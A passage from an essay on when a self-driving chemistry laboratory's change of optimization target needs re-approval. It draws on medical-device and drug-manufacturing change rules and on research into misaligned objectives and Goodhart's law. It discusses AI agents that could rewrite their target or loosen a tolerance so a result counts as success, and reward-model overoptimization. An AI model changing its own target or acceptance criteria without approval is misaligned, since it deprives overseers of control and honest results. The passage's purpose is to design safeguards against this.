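Chemists adjust targets constantly, and the obvious objection to the strict position is that they would spend their time collecting signatures. Part of the answer is that some edits to the code leave the target as it was. Suppose an operator replaces J with mJ + n, where m is positive, for example by expressing yield as a percentage instead of a fraction. If the surrogate model scales with the data, the score μ + κσ becomes

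m(μ + κσ) + n,

which ranks every setting in the same order as before. The laboratory will choose the same experiments, so there is nothing new to approve. Taking the logarithm of the yield is different. The best setting remains the best, but the model's predictions and uncertainties change shape, and the laboratory may try other settings on the way there.

The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Suppose that in the invented laboratory's new target, S − λK, K is the cost of solvent per mole of P, and a litre of solvent costs one unit. A dilute setting has a selectivity of 0.95 and needs 1.1 litres of solvent per mole of P, while a concentrated setting has a selectivity of 0.90 and needs 0.4 litres.

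| λ | Score of the dilute setting | Score of the concentrated setting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.895 | 0.880 |
| 0.10 | 0.840 | 0.860 |

Raising λ from 0.05 to 0.10 changes one number in a configuration file and moves the preferred experiment from the dilute solution to the concentrated one. Exempting all small edits would allow this change without re-authorization. A series of small edits could also add up to a new target that nobody approved. For AI products, CERRE suggests that the authorities consider a periodic review of whether minor updates have together become a substantial modification, though it warns that this would add to the burden on companies.

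Approval need not take long. In Liu and colleagues' system, it consisted of one card per campaign. A new authorization need not repeat the whole assessment. CERRE reports that, under the Commission's general guide to product rules, a manufacturer that substantially modifies a product does not have to redo tests on aspects the modification does not affect. For a laboratory, this would mean keeping the existing assessment of the pumps and ventilation and assessing only what the new target affects.

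That question can extend beyond the reaction vessel. In another example from CERRE, a hospital uses several AI systems in sequence, one of which estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Its provider recalibrates it under a plan that the assessors had already seen. A second system, which uses those estimates to set its alarms, may then perform worse although nobody has changed it. The waste bottle in the invented laboratory could likewise be affected by a change made elsewhere.

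### What the position can concede

The strict side must concede the permissive side's point about κ, the weight on uncertainty. If a new target needs approval because it leads to different experiments, a large change in κ should need approval too. This is consistent with the strict position, which is that the authorization covers whatever the approvers relied on when they judged the plan. That includes the target and may also include the rule for choosing experiments and the budget.

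Even if the target is part of what was authorized, approvers may authorize more than one at the start. They could approve yield, selectivity and any weighted combination of the two, as long as their evidence covers the experiments those targets would lead to. Similarly, under the AI Act, changes to a system that keeps learning in use do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and the initial assessment covered them. CERRE points out that providers therefore have a strategic choice about how broadly to define the initial assessment. A laboratory has the same choice, and a broader permission requires more testing. The laboratory would still need some way to rank possible changes of target by importance.

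If the equipment can contain the worst permitted reaction and the possible products are harmless, a new authorization might require only a signature confirming that both are still true. Those who hold the strict position cannot easily drop that signature, because someone has to check whether the products are harmless under the new target.

However, a signature alone does little for safety. A researcher can satisfy the strict rule by approving a new objective without checking which experiments it favours, and learn nothing about the hazards. The position gives good reason for someone with the proper authority to decide on a change of target, but it does not cover what that person should examine.

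## The case for changes agreed in advance and a limited review

On the middle position, the person who signs the re-authorization should examine only the experiments that the new target makes likely and existing evidence does not cover. The approvers decide in advance how much checking each kind of change needs.

Let D be the tested conditions and R an untested region that reviewers have since assessed, with q(D) and q(R) the shares of runs in each. Suppose the chance of a harmful accident is at most ε_D per run in D and ε_R per run in R, and the software blocks every other setting. The average risk per run is then at most

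q(D)ε_D + q(R)ε_R.

This argument applies the permissive argument to a smaller set of experiments, all of which someone has evidence about. Reviewing fewer experiments can save a lot of work. The invented laboratory has four settings, and ten values of each give 10,000 combinations. If a new target moves the laboratory into a region with three values of each setting, the reviewers have 81 combinations to consider, less than 1% of the total.

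The nearest working models for such a scheme are in medical software and drug manufacturing.

### Change plans for medical software

Manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices keep improving their software, and in the United States a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new application. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get permission for such changes in advance. FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, set out the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and assess their impact. The agency reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again.

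In a January 2025 webinar on the previous version of the guidance, the FDA advised manufacturers to include in a plan only a few specific changes that they can verify. They should set the acceptance criteria in advance and assess each change alone, its effect on the others, and all the changes together. A plan that allowed "any target the chemists choose" would not meet these conditions.

One example from the webinar resembles a change of target in which the old target becomes a constraint. The manufacturer of an imaging system that highlights possible cancerous lesions wants it to work faster. The plan allows this if sensitivity (the share of real lesions the system detects) and specificity (the share of negative cases it correctly leaves unmarked) stay above set levels. After retraining, the software processes images 20% faster and its performance is statistically equivalent to the original,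 so the manufacturer does not need to apply again. However, the manufacturer would need a new application to sell a version for use with a different dosing regimen of the imaging drug, which the plan did not mention.

A plan cannot change what the device is for. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the current version keeps changes within the device's intended use and generally within its indications, which are the conditions and patients it is meant for. The limit on indications has some flexibility. FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025) noted that the previous version allowed "certain modifications to the indications for use", and the FDA's webinar gave the example of authorizing a device for a specific subgroup of its original patient population. *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the International Medical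 Device Regulators Forum also limited plans for medical software to the original intended use.

Which targets a laboratory's plan could cover would depend largely on how the approvers word the purpose. If the purpose is "finding better conditions for making P", selectivity and solvent cost fit it but toxicity does not. Staff could not simply add a target to the plan later, since revising a device plan generally requires a new application.

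### Protocols for changing how a medicine is made

Drug manufacturers have a similar tool, the post-approval change management protocol. The European Union introduced it through 2010 guidelines, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions and answers on post approval change management protocols (PACMP)*. ICH later included it in its Q12 guideline, *Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management* (2019).

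The company first submits a protocol that describes the change, its risks, the tests it will run and the results it must obtain. Once the regulator approves the protocol, the company runs the tests. If the results meet the criteria, it reports the change under the category agreed in the protocol, which may be less strict than usual. For example, it might only have to notify the regulator of a change that would otherwise need prior approval. If they don't, the company must use the ordinary procedure.

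Permission under a protocol can also lapse before the company uses it. If new information appears after approval, the company must check whether its risk assessment still holds. If the risk has increased, the agreed category no longer applies. Suppose the invented laboratory's approvers accept solvent cost as a future target in January, and in June the chemists learn that B decomposes in concentrated solutions. Under a similar rule, the January approval would no longer be enough.

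Under Q12, a protocol may not introduce additional risk to patients, and a change that needs new clinical or non-clinical safety data is unsuitable for one. By analogy, a laboratory could switch to a listed target without further approval only if existing hazard evidence covered the experiments. If the new target required new hazard tests, someone would have to approve the results before the switch.

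The guideline also covers processes controlled by optimization algorithms. For these, a company may be able to treat a step's measured outputs, rather than its settings, as binding, provided it monitors every parameter that could affect quality. A laboratory could similarly set limits on measured heat release or unreacted reagent. Such limits would probably suit a change of target better than fixed settings would, but only if the instruments can measure those quantities in time.

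Adoption of ICH Q12 has been slow. Pharmaceutical Technology's *ICH Q12 and Post-Approval Changes* (2025) reported that only three ICH countries had fully implemented the guideline. A company that sells in many countries needs many regulators to accept its protocol, whereas a laboratory may need only its own safety committee to do so.

### Permissions that lapse when performance falls

Advance approval does not settle what should happen if the laboratory performs worse afterwards. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, address this problem for deployed robots, such as those that deliver meals in care homes. Each permission covers one robot, one class of task and one site. If the robot fails the conditions for keeping its permission, the scheme automatically suspends the permission and lowers it by one autonomy level. A minor injury or near miss also leads to suspension, and an injury that needs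 treatment leads to revocation.

A robot would need at least 400 supervised hours, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours (or one in 400), to qualify for conditional autonomy in a care home. Eide and Holt acknowledge that nobody has validated these thresholds empirically. Their preprint comes from Wybe Labs, which developed two of the scheme's three layers.

A new target would not trigger a suspension by itself. A robot told to deliver meals faster is presumably still doing the same class of task, so it would keep its permission until its record got worse. In a chemical laboratory, the first sign of a worse record might be a runaway reaction, so the approvers could choose a condition that fails earlier, such as requiring at least 95% of the last 40 runs to be in tested conditions. A third run outside those conditions among the last 40 would then move the laboratory from Level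 3 to Level 2, where a person monitors it continuously, even if all three runs had gone well.

### Which edits need a review

Approvers can use Q12's reporting categories to decide whether an edit to the target needs only a record, a notification, or prior approval. The classification below is a synthesis for self-driving laboratories, and no regulator has adopted it.

| Edit | Example in the invented laboratory | Suggested treatment |
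|---|---|---|
| New weights on the same aims | λ, the weight on solvent cost, rises from 0.05 to 0.10 | Notify, if evidence covers the likely experiments |
| Constraint turned into an aim | A limit on unreacted B becomes a penalty in the score | Prior approval, as a change to the limits |
| Penalty dropped | The score no longer falls when the laboratory uses extra B | Prior approval, unless evidence covers the likely experiments |
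| New measured quantity | The laboratory starts to optimize the colour of P | Prior approval and supervised first runs |
| Target written by an AI agent | The agent replaces solvent cost with speed | A person approves the target, then treats it like the same edit by a chemist |

Changing only the weights on a fixed set of aims is the easiest case. For any positive weights, the setting with the highest weighted score lies on the Pareto front, because any setting off the front scores lower than another that is better on one aim and no worse on the rest. Approvers could therefore assess the settings along the predicted front once and then accept any positive weights. They would also have to assess the exploratory runs, which can fall far from the front.

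Turning a constraint into an aim is more serious. Suppose the laboratory maximizes yield and may leave no more than 10% of the added B unreacted at the end of the feed. One setting yields 80% and leaves 8% of the B, and another yields 88% and leaves 20%, so the constraint rules out the second. If the chemists replace the constraint with a penalty of half a point for each percent of unreacted B, the settings score 76 and 78, and the previously forbidden setting ranks higher. Even the permissive position would require a review here if the constraint belonged to the approved limits.

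A penalty can keep a laboratory out of a hazardous region even if the chemists added it for another reason. For example, they might have penalized extra B only to save money, which kept the laboratory near 1.0 equivalents. Without the penalty, the laboratory may try 1.5 equivalents. If A and B react one to one, a third of that B has no A to react with and can instead react with P or end up in the waste bottle.

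A new quantity is easier to handle if the old records contain the information needed to calculate it. The chemists can calculate selectivity from earlier runs if the instruments recorded how much A was left, and they can calculate solvent cost from the settings and the yield. But if nobody measured colour or kept the samples, the laboratory has to run new experiments to get data for a model before anyone can predict which experiments the new target will lead to.

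### When an AI agent manages the campaign

Möller and colleagues' software, *La Agente Óptima*, uses AI agents to do much of the work of setting up a campaign. A person states the scientific objective in ordinary language. A coordinating agent interprets it and has a specialist agent write a Python program that runs the repeated cycle of experiments with consistent settings. The coordinating agent monitors progress and can revise the campaign or propose experiments itself when scientific judgment is needed. A separate service stores the optimization's state and records how it generated each suggestion, including the model's prediction and uncertainty.

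In one campaign, the agent had to find a liquid formulation whose droplets met the surface at an angle, called the contact angle, of 65° ± 1°. It found and corrected a measurement failure, and the angle fell from 71.4° to 67.8°. The agent then concluded that the available reagents probably could not reach the target and recommended changing the formulation. If it had widened the tolerance to ±3°, 67.8° would have counted as a success.

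Möller and colleagues describe the architecture without setting a rule on who may change the target. The service that connects the agent to the RoboChem-Flex platform allows only one active campaign and rejects requests that conflict with the robot's current state, but neither check concerns the target. The logs would help someone reconstruct a change afterwards. To prevent unapproved changes, the operators could store the target where the agent can read it but not edit it, and have the agent submit proposed changes to a person. They could also let the agent choose freely from a list of targets that the approvers had already assessed.

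### A procedure for the review

The following procedure combines these rules with the way Bayesian optimization works. There is no known test of it on a real laboratory. In the example, the invented laboratory changes its target from yield to selectivity and solvent cost, and the numbers are again invented.

1. **Run the new target on the existing surrogate model.** The chemists recalculate the score of each of 120 past runs under the new target and refit the model. They then draw one possible relation between settings and scores from the model, treat it as the truth, and let the algorithm choose 40 simulated experiments. Repeating this with 200 different draws produces 8,000 proposals without using any reagent.

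2. **Mark the proposals outside tested conditions.** Of the 8,000 proposals, 3,200 lie near the old cluster at 45 °C and 1.0 mol/L. Another 4,400 fall between 2.0 and 3.0 mol/L and between 20 and 40 °C, where the laboratory has hardly worked. The other 400 are scattered across the rest of the approved space.

3. **Assess the hazards there.** The reviewers concentrate on the group of 4,400. A litre of solution with 3.0 moles of A can release about three times as much heat as one with 1.0 mole, so they check whether the cooling can cope at each feed time. They also check the waste bottle, which may now receive more unreacted A and B. If they cannot show that short feeds are safe, they exclude them. The software blocks the regions of the 400 scattered proposals until someone assesses them.

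4. **Run under closer supervision.** The laboratory drops from Level 3 to Level 2. The operators compare the measured temperatures and the amounts of unreacted B with the values that the hazard assessment predicted.

5. **Restore autonomy on a stated criterion.** Before the first real run, the approvers write down how many runs in the new region the laboratory must complete without violating a constraint, and how closely the measurements must match the predictions. Runs near the old cluster do not count toward this number. If the laboratory fails the criterion, it stays at Level 2 while the reviewers find out why.

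The blocking in the third step temporarily narrows the laboratory's limits. Someone who holds the permissive position could object that this takes away a freedom the approvers had already granted. Proponents of the middle position can reply that the approvers had evidence for only part of the original space, and that the old target had kept the laboratory mostly within that part.

### What the dry run can miss

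The procedure is weakest in its first step, which uses a model fitted to the old campaign. Most of the data come from the region that was good for yield, so the predictions are least reliable where the new target is most likely to differ from the old one.

A small prediction error can change which setting scores higher. With λ at 0.05, the dilute setting compared earlier scored 0.895 and the concentrated one 0.880, so a dry run that predicted these scores would favour the dilute setting. But if the concentrated setting's selectivity is actually 0.93, not the predicted 0.90, its score is 0.910. An exploratory run could reveal this, and the real laboratory could then move to a region that the reviewers had not thought worth assessing.

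The opposite error, overestimating the concentrated setting's selectivity, does less harm. With λ at 0.10, the concentrated setting scores 0.860 in the dry run and the dilute setting scores 0.840. If the concentrated setting's true selectivity is only 0.87, its score is 0.830, and the laboratory will return to dilute solutions after a few low-scoring runs. The reviewers will have assessed a region that the laboratory hardly uses.

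Using many draws from the model helps because some will include higher selectivities than the average prediction. But this works only if the model's uncertainty is realistic, and a model fitted to one small region can be overconfident elsewhere. Operators can also repeat the dry run after every ten supervised experiments, when the model has some data from the new region.

The dry run is even less informative about experiments that an AI agent proposes. Möller and colleagues cite a study by Gupta and colleagues in which randomly shuffling the measured results left an agent's performance essentially unchanged. The agent apparently chose experiments based on what it had learned in training and made little use of the new data. Simulating a Bayesian algorithm would not predict such an agent's choices.

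Blocking unassessed settings is therefore the most important safeguard in the procedure. If the dry run misses a region, the laboratory must pause for review before experimenting there, so the error causes a delay instead of an unreviewed experiment. The regions that remain open still need a sound hazard assessment, because a model of selectivity or cost cannot predict an explosion.

Frequent stops would also defeat the purpose of running the laboratory unattended. If 5% of the choices in a 40-experiment campaign fall outside the assessed regions, the laboratory stops about twice. If the dry run was badly wrong and half fall outside, it stops about twenty times, often at night, and the staff will be tempted to open the blocked regions without a review.

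## How far the experiments move when the target changes

Reviewers who plan to examine only the experiments that are likely under a new target need to know how far those experiments will be from the old ones. The distance can be anywhere from zero to the full width of every approved range. It depends mainly on how the new score varies with the settings, and partly on how the algorithm searches.

### Corners and interior optima

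Some targets rise or fall steadily with every setting, in a direction that does not depend on the other settings. Their best point is at a corner of the approved limits, because moving any setting that is between its bounds to the better bound raises the score, and repeating this for each setting ends at a corner.

Suppose the owners of the invented laboratory set a target of minimizing only solvent, reagent B and equipment time. Concentrated solutions use less solvent and short feeds take less time, so the best run has 3.0 mol/L of A, 1.0 equivalents of B and a 10-minute feed, at any temperature. The concentration in the old runs near 1.0 mol/L differed from that of the best run by 80% of the concentration range.

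With d settings there are 2^d corners, which is 16 for four settings and 1,024 for ten. Much of the space also lies close to some boundary. The middle 90% of one range is more than 5% away from both of its ends, so the share of the whole space within 5% of at least one edge is

1 − 0.9^d,

or 34% for four settings and 65% for ten. Even a laboratory that chose its settings at random would often work near a limit. It would almost never work near a corner, because the part of a four-setting space within 5% of a bound in every setting is only 0.1⁴, or one ten-thousandth of the total. A long record of varied runs can therefore contain nothing close to the point that a cost target favours.

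Yield often has its best point inside the limits. If the vessel is too cold the reaction is slow, and if it is too hot the product may break down. Let *t* be the temperature as a fraction of its range, from 0 at 0 °C to 1 at 60 °C. Near its best value *a*, the yield is roughly

Y = Y₀ − h(*t* − *a*)²,

where h measures how sharply the yield falls on either side. If the chemists now subtract a heating cost c*t* from the score, the best temperature moves down by c/(2h) of the range. In the invented laboratory the old optimum was 45 °C, so *a* is 0.75. Let the heating cost be worth 10 points of yield across the whole range.

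| h | Yield lost by running at 0 °C instead of 45 °C | New best temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56 points | 42 °C |
| 10 | 5.6 points | 15 °C |
| 5 | 2.8 points | 0 °C, the lower limit |

Adding the same heating cost to the target moves a sharp optimum by 3 °C but moves a flat one to the limit. An optimum inside the limits therefore stays near its old position only if the new target still includes the old aim and that aim depends strongly on the setting.

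The formula describes a single smooth peak, but a score can have two peaks, and the optimum can switch from one to the other. For the dilute and concentrated settings compared earlier, this happens when λ, the weight on solvent cost, passes about 0.071.

Even a short move can take a laboratory out of its old cluster, because small shifts in several settings add up. Suppose the old runs spanned 20% of each setting's range, and the new runs span a region of the same size, shifted by 10% of the range in every setting. The two regions overlap by half in each setting, so with d settings they share (1/2)^d of the old region, which is 6% for four settings and 0.1% for ten.

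### Quantities that the target leaves out

Optimizing for cost alone ends at a corner because the target ignores everything that gets worse there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a general version of this problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world and prefers more of each, but the machine's target covers only J of them, where J < L. The attributes compete for limited resources. A state *s* lists the amount of each attribute, and the possible states are those with C(*s*) ≤ 0, where C increases whenever any attribute does. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

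They prove that if the machine's improvements settle at a final state, every attribute the target omits is at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the target covers, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

One example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers give equal value to advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the target covers only revenue and engagement quality, and the other two can fall to zero, the system ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement quality, for a total of about 14.

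A further theorem states that, for any level of value the person might choose, the machine will eventually push the total value below it if some omitted attribute has a low enough floor. This holds when the possible states worth at least a given amount form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must make the state either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns from each attribute tend to produce this condition.

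In a laboratory, the omitted attributes might include spare cooling capacity or the purity of the product. The theorems also apply to the old target, since yield leaves things out too, but changing the target changes which attributes are omitted. Approved limits can set the floors for these attributes. If the limits require a certain spare cooling capacity, the theorem predicts that optimizing a target that omits cooling will drive the capacity down to that requirement. Without such a requirement, the capacity can fall as low as the permitted settings allow.

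Real chemistry only partly satisfies the assumptions. The attributes need not compete, since diluting a solution may both improve purity and reduce the cooling load. The theorems also describe a machine that optimizes to completion, whereas a campaign may stop after 40 experiments. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) places Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work among proposals to limit how hard a machine optimizes, and a small experimental budget is a mild limit of that kind.

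In the same model, frequent changes of target can be a remedy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the person replace the target at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that matter most in the current state. If the machine never wastes resources, small steps are certain to make the person better off. This guarantee holds only near the current state, so the machine must not change the world faster than the person can respond. If the machine might waste resources, the person's best guaranteed result comes from switching it off immediately. For a laboratory, this suggests that how far the experiments move between human checks matters more than how often someone changes the target.

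### Predictions far from the old runs

The surrogate model is unreliable far from the old data, which weakens the dry run. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimize it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four forms. In the extremal form, selecting for high values of a measure leads to conditions where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. For a self-driving laboratory, the measure is the predicted score and the goal is the score the experiment would give.

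Manheim and Garrabrant describe two causes. One is a model that is too simple, though accurate enough where people collected the data. Suppose the invented laboratory's yield, in percent, depends on the concentration *c* as

85 − 2(*c* − 1) − 3(*c* − 1)²,

and the surrogate model has learned only the straight-line part. At 1.2 mol/L it predicts 84.6% and the true yield is 84.5%, a difference that the instruments would probably miss. At 3.0 mol/L it predicts 81% and the true yield is 69%. While the laboratory worked near 1.0 mol/L, the missing term did not matter.

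The other cause is a change of regime, where the relationship itself changes beyond some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. In the invented laboratory, P might stay dissolved up to 2.5 mol/L and form a solid above that. No amount of data from dilute solutions would reliably predict what happens above that concentration. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of intelligent agents, says that such failures come with little or no warning, because ordinary conditions do not trigger them.

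Optimizing a flawed measure does not always do harm. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur. If such gaps are common enough, further optimization can make the true result worse; otherwise, it may only stop helping. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports the harmful pattern in tests of programs that predict the quality of an AI system's answers. Optimizing against such a program first raised and then lowered a reference score for quality, and the decline was smaller with larger programs.

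A laboratory soon stops testing settings whose scores it overestimated, because it measures the true scores. But the few poor runs before then still take place at extreme settings, so a reviewer should count them as part of the move.

### Why the search itself visits the edges

Bayesian optimization can send experiments to the edges even when the best point is in the middle, because it scores points higher when their predicted results are uncertain. Uncertainty is usually highest at the boundary because past runs can't surround a point there as they can in the middle. In a space with four settings, a corner has neighbours in only one of sixteen directions.

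Suppose a surrogate model has one past run, at the centre of the space, and an uncertainty of 10 points of yield wherever it has no information. With a common type of model, the uncertainty at distance r from that run is

σ = 10√(1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²)),

where ℓ is the distance over which results stay similar. Let ℓ be half the width of a range. With four settings, the middle of a face of the space is 0.5 range widths from the centre and a corner is 1.0 away, so their uncertainties are about 8.0 and 9.9 points. If κ, the weight on uncertainty, is 2, the corner gains almost 4 points on the face. The algorithm would choose the corner even if its predicted yield were 3 points lower.

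The effect fades as data accumulate, but designers sometimes add exploration deliberately. Pilon, Savino and colleagues report six case studies on RoboChem-Flex in *A flexible and affordable self-driving laboratory for automated reaction optimization*. In one, the software raised the weight on uncertainty whenever three consecutive experiments gave similar yields. It found its best conditions after 13 of 35 optimization runs, then spent 21 runs elsewhere and found nothing better. In another, the software chose half of every batch only to reduce the model's uncertainty.

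A campaign can therefore spend much of its time far from its optimum. Möller and colleagues compared their AI agent's campaign with a human-directed one on the same reaction and platform. In the human-directed campaign, 27 of 50 experiments produced no measurable yield, compared with 2 of 23 in the agent's. The agent also started at the limits, with six initial experiments that included the lowest and highest permitted amounts of each reagent.

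Mapping a Pareto front is another reason to visit extremes. The front runs between the best settings for each aim taken alone, so a full map has to include those settings. Many mapping methods choose experiments to enlarge the hypervolume, the region of outcomes that at least one result on the front equals or beats, and extending an end of the front enlarges this region.

In Pilon and colleagues' campaign with three aims, the software fitted a separate model to each aim. Each batch began with three experiments, one chosen from each model for its aim alone, and then added three that balanced the aims. Half of the proposals were therefore attempts to reach the ends of the Pareto front. Candidates at those ends can be useless in practice. In a computer-only search for laser materials, Möller and colleagues' agent singled out a candidate that was on the front because it was rigid, although it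 emitted almost no light.

### Measured shifts in chemical campaigns

One campaign on RoboChem-Flex comes close to a pure change of target. It used an enzyme to convert a molecule with two similar reactive sites. Reaction at one site gives the main product, and reaction at the other gives a by-product. Pilon and colleagues first maximized the main product, then reused the data to maximize the by-product so they could make enough of it to study. The table compares the best conditions for the two targets, with amounts relative to the starting material.

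| Setting | Permitted range | Best for main product | Best for by-product | Shift as share of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in reactor (min) | 5–90 | 54.6 | 83.0 | 33% |
| Temperature (°C) | 25–40 | 33 | 29 | 27% |
| Main enzyme (mol%) | 0.05–0.2 | 0.050 | 0.122 | 48% |
| Coenzyme (equivalents) | 0.25–1 | 0.589 | 0.44 | 20% |
| Recycling enzyme (mol%) | 0.025–0.1 | 0.063 | 0.032 | 41% |
| Sodium formate (equivalents) | 2.5–10 | 4.03 | 2.50 | 20% |

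The average shift is 32% of the range. Two values picked at random from a range differ by a third of it on average, so the old optimum would have been little help in guessing the new one. The main enzyme also changed, from one of four candidates to another. The first conditions gave a 58% yield of the main product with only traces of by-product, while the second gave the two products in almost equal amounts.

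Some of this shift may be noise. Each set of conditions came from only a few experiments, and if the result hardly depends on the amount of coenzyme, two campaigns with the same target could also end with different amounts. Repeating the first campaign with its original target would show how large this variation is.

Pilon and colleagues changed the reagents on the same platform. They optimized the yield of one coupling reaction, then used its data to speed up the optimization of a second with different starting materials. The best temperature barely moved, from 129 to 131 °C in a range of 110 to 150 °C. The time in the reactor shifted by 59% of its range, the amount of catalyst by 55%, the amount of base by 93% and the amount of one starting material by 22%. The average shift across all five settings was 47%. Most approvers would want to review new starting materials, and the shift after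 the change of target was about two-thirds as large as this average. Two pairs of campaigns are too few to establish a general rule.

Optima can occur at the limits in practice. In a campaign to replace a hydrogen atom with its heavier form, deuterium, the best conditions were at the top of the range for all five numeric settings that Pilon and colleagues plot.

| Setting | Permitted range | Best conditions |
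|---|---|---|
| Time in reactor (min) | 5–90 | 90 |
| Light intensity (%) | 25–100 | 100 |
| Photocatalyst (mol%) | 5–20 | 20 |
| Thiol co-catalyst (mol%) | 5–20 | 20 |
| Heavy water (equivalents) | 9.2–49 | 49 |

Pilon and colleagues suggest that stronger light or longer times might improve the result further. They did not try a cost target here, but if raising each of these settings adds to the cost, switching to cost alone would move every setting from its maximum to its minimum, or 100% of its range.

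A small weight on speed may have had a similar effect in the campaign that explored after finding its optimum. Its target weighted yield nine times as heavily as short reaction time. The best conditions used the shortest permitted time (2 minutes, in a range of 2 to 30), the lowest concentration, and the largest amount of one reagent. Without a matching campaign for yield alone, nobody can tell whether the weight on time led to the 2-minute reaction time.

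Möller and colleagues later ran the same reaction on the same platform, this time changing the target partway through. They began with yield and a "green score" that penalized heavy use of catalyst, reagents and light, then switched to yield alone. The best yield rose from 48.5% to 58.8%, and the green score of the best run fell from 82.5 to 74.4 out of 100. The eight-point fall suggests a modest move toward heavier use of materials or light, but the score combines several settings, so the shift in each cannot be calculated from it. Because the old target already included yield, the search for the new one did not have to start from a distant region. The recorded run with the highest green score, 100, had a yield of only 15.2%, so switching to the green score alone would have moved the experiments much further.

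Sometimes one set of conditions is nearly the best for several aims. Pilon and colleagues' campaign maximized yield, enantiomeric excess (how far one mirror-image form of the product outweighs the other) and the ratio between two other forms. The software found conditions with more than 99% yield and more than 99% enantiomeric excess, so an operator who switched the target from one of these to the other would gain almost nothing by changing the conditions. Switching the target to the ratio might still justify a change, since the ratio was 1:1.4 and earlier chemists had reported 1:2 under different conditions.

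Yield and conversion are another pair of targets that often rise together. Conversion is the share of the starting material that reacts, and in a reaction that makes one molecule of product from each molecule of starting material, yield cannot exceed it. In *Combining Bayesian optimization and automation to simultaneously optimize reaction conditions and routes*, Schilter, Pacheco Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) gave yield a weight of 0.9 and conversion 0.1, partly so that a reaction with some activity would score better than one with none. Changing those weights would probably matter little where most of the converted material becomes product, but would matter more where yield and conversion diverge, as they did for the hypochlorite oxidants in the azo-compound campaign.

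A successful campaign may visit very little of the permitted space. Schilter and colleagues' grid had 12,036 combinations, and two of their three algorithms reached 80% conversion for all four starting materials within 23 experiments, or about 0.2% of the grid. The highest permitted temperature depended on the solvent's boiling point. Dichloromethane boils near 40 °C, so its highest grid temperature would be 35 °C, while a solvent with a high boiling point could go up to 95 °C. A new target that favours a solvent with a higher boiling point therefore also opens temperatures that the old solvent ruled out.

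These researchers were looking for better conditions or mapping a trade-off, and none of them tested whether an authorization still held. The comparisons above also use only the best conditions, which may be a small share of the conditions each laboratory tried. Pilon and colleagues have published their raw optimization data, so someone could calculate where all their runs fell before and after the target changed.

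### Which changes predict a large move

The experiments are most likely to move far when the new target rewards something that improves steadily toward a limit, such as lower cost, higher speed or less reagent, and the old target no longer counteracts it. Favouring a competing product can also move them far, as it did with the enzyme, and may change the choice of catalyst or solvent as well as the numeric settings. The effect of adding a cost term while keeping yield is harder to judge, because it depends on how much the yield changes with the settings.

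The chemists can estimate that flatness before they switch. Many surrogate models include a length scale for each setting, which is roughly how far the setting must change before the predicted result changes much. One of the optimization programs that Möller and colleagues' software uses reports these values. If the old yield model has a long length scale for concentration, yield will do little to keep the optimizer from changing the concentration once solvent cost enters the score.

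Past runs provide another check. Suppose the invented laboratory's old runs lie between 0.8 and 1.2 mol/L, and the chemists rescore them under the new target. If the scores peak at 1.0 mol/L and fall on both sides, the new optimum may well be close to the old one, although a second peak could exist elsewhere. If the scores are still rising at 1.2 mol/L, the data don't show where the rise will stop, so the reviewers should assume that the laboratory could run experiments at concentrations up to 3.0 mol/L.

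## Hazards in combinations of settings that are each allowed

Neither running the hypothetical laboratory at 3.0 mol/L, the top of its approved concentration range, nor cooling the vessel to 5 °C is dangerous in itself. But when a reaction releases heat, much of the danger depends on how hot the mixture would get if the cooling stopped, and that depends on temperature, concentration and feed time together. Approvers could therefore easily miss a hazardous experiment if they relied on ranges tested one setting at a time, which ICH Q8 does not accept as a design space.

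### The temperature after a cooling failure

For a worst case, engineers assume that a mixture loses no heat to its surroundings, so that all the energy goes into warming it. They call these conditions adiabatic. The adiabatic temperature rise is

ΔT_ad = Qc / (ρC_p),

where Q is the heat of reaction per mole, c the concentration, ρ the density and C_p the heat capacity, which is the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one kelvin (the same step as 1 °C). IChemE's *Technical Process Safety Seminar*, a course from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, uses this rise to judge how severe an accident could be.

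*Thermal Process Safety* (1993), a handbook from ESCIS, a safety commission of the Swiss chemical industry, lists typical values of about 150 kJ/mol for the heat released by a sulfonation and 1.6 to 2.0 kJ per kilogram per kelvin for the heat capacity of organic liquids. If the reaction in the invented laboratory releases 150 kJ/mol and a litre of the mixture takes 1.8 kJ to warm by one kelvin, the adiabatic temperature rise is 83 K at 1.0 mol/L and 250 K at 3.0 mol/L.

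The mixture can heat up by the full amount only if all the reagents are in the vessel and none has reacted. Chemists feed reagent B slowly to avoid this, because the cooling can then remove the heat as B reacts. Accumulation, X, is the fraction of the added reagent that has not yet reacted and can still release heat. If the cooling fails and the feed stops at the end of the addition, the mixture reaches

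T_fail = T_p + XΔT_ad,

where T_p is the temperature of the process. Masaryk University (2020) teaches this formula in a safety lecture, which also points out that a cooling failure can do the most damage when accumulation is highest.

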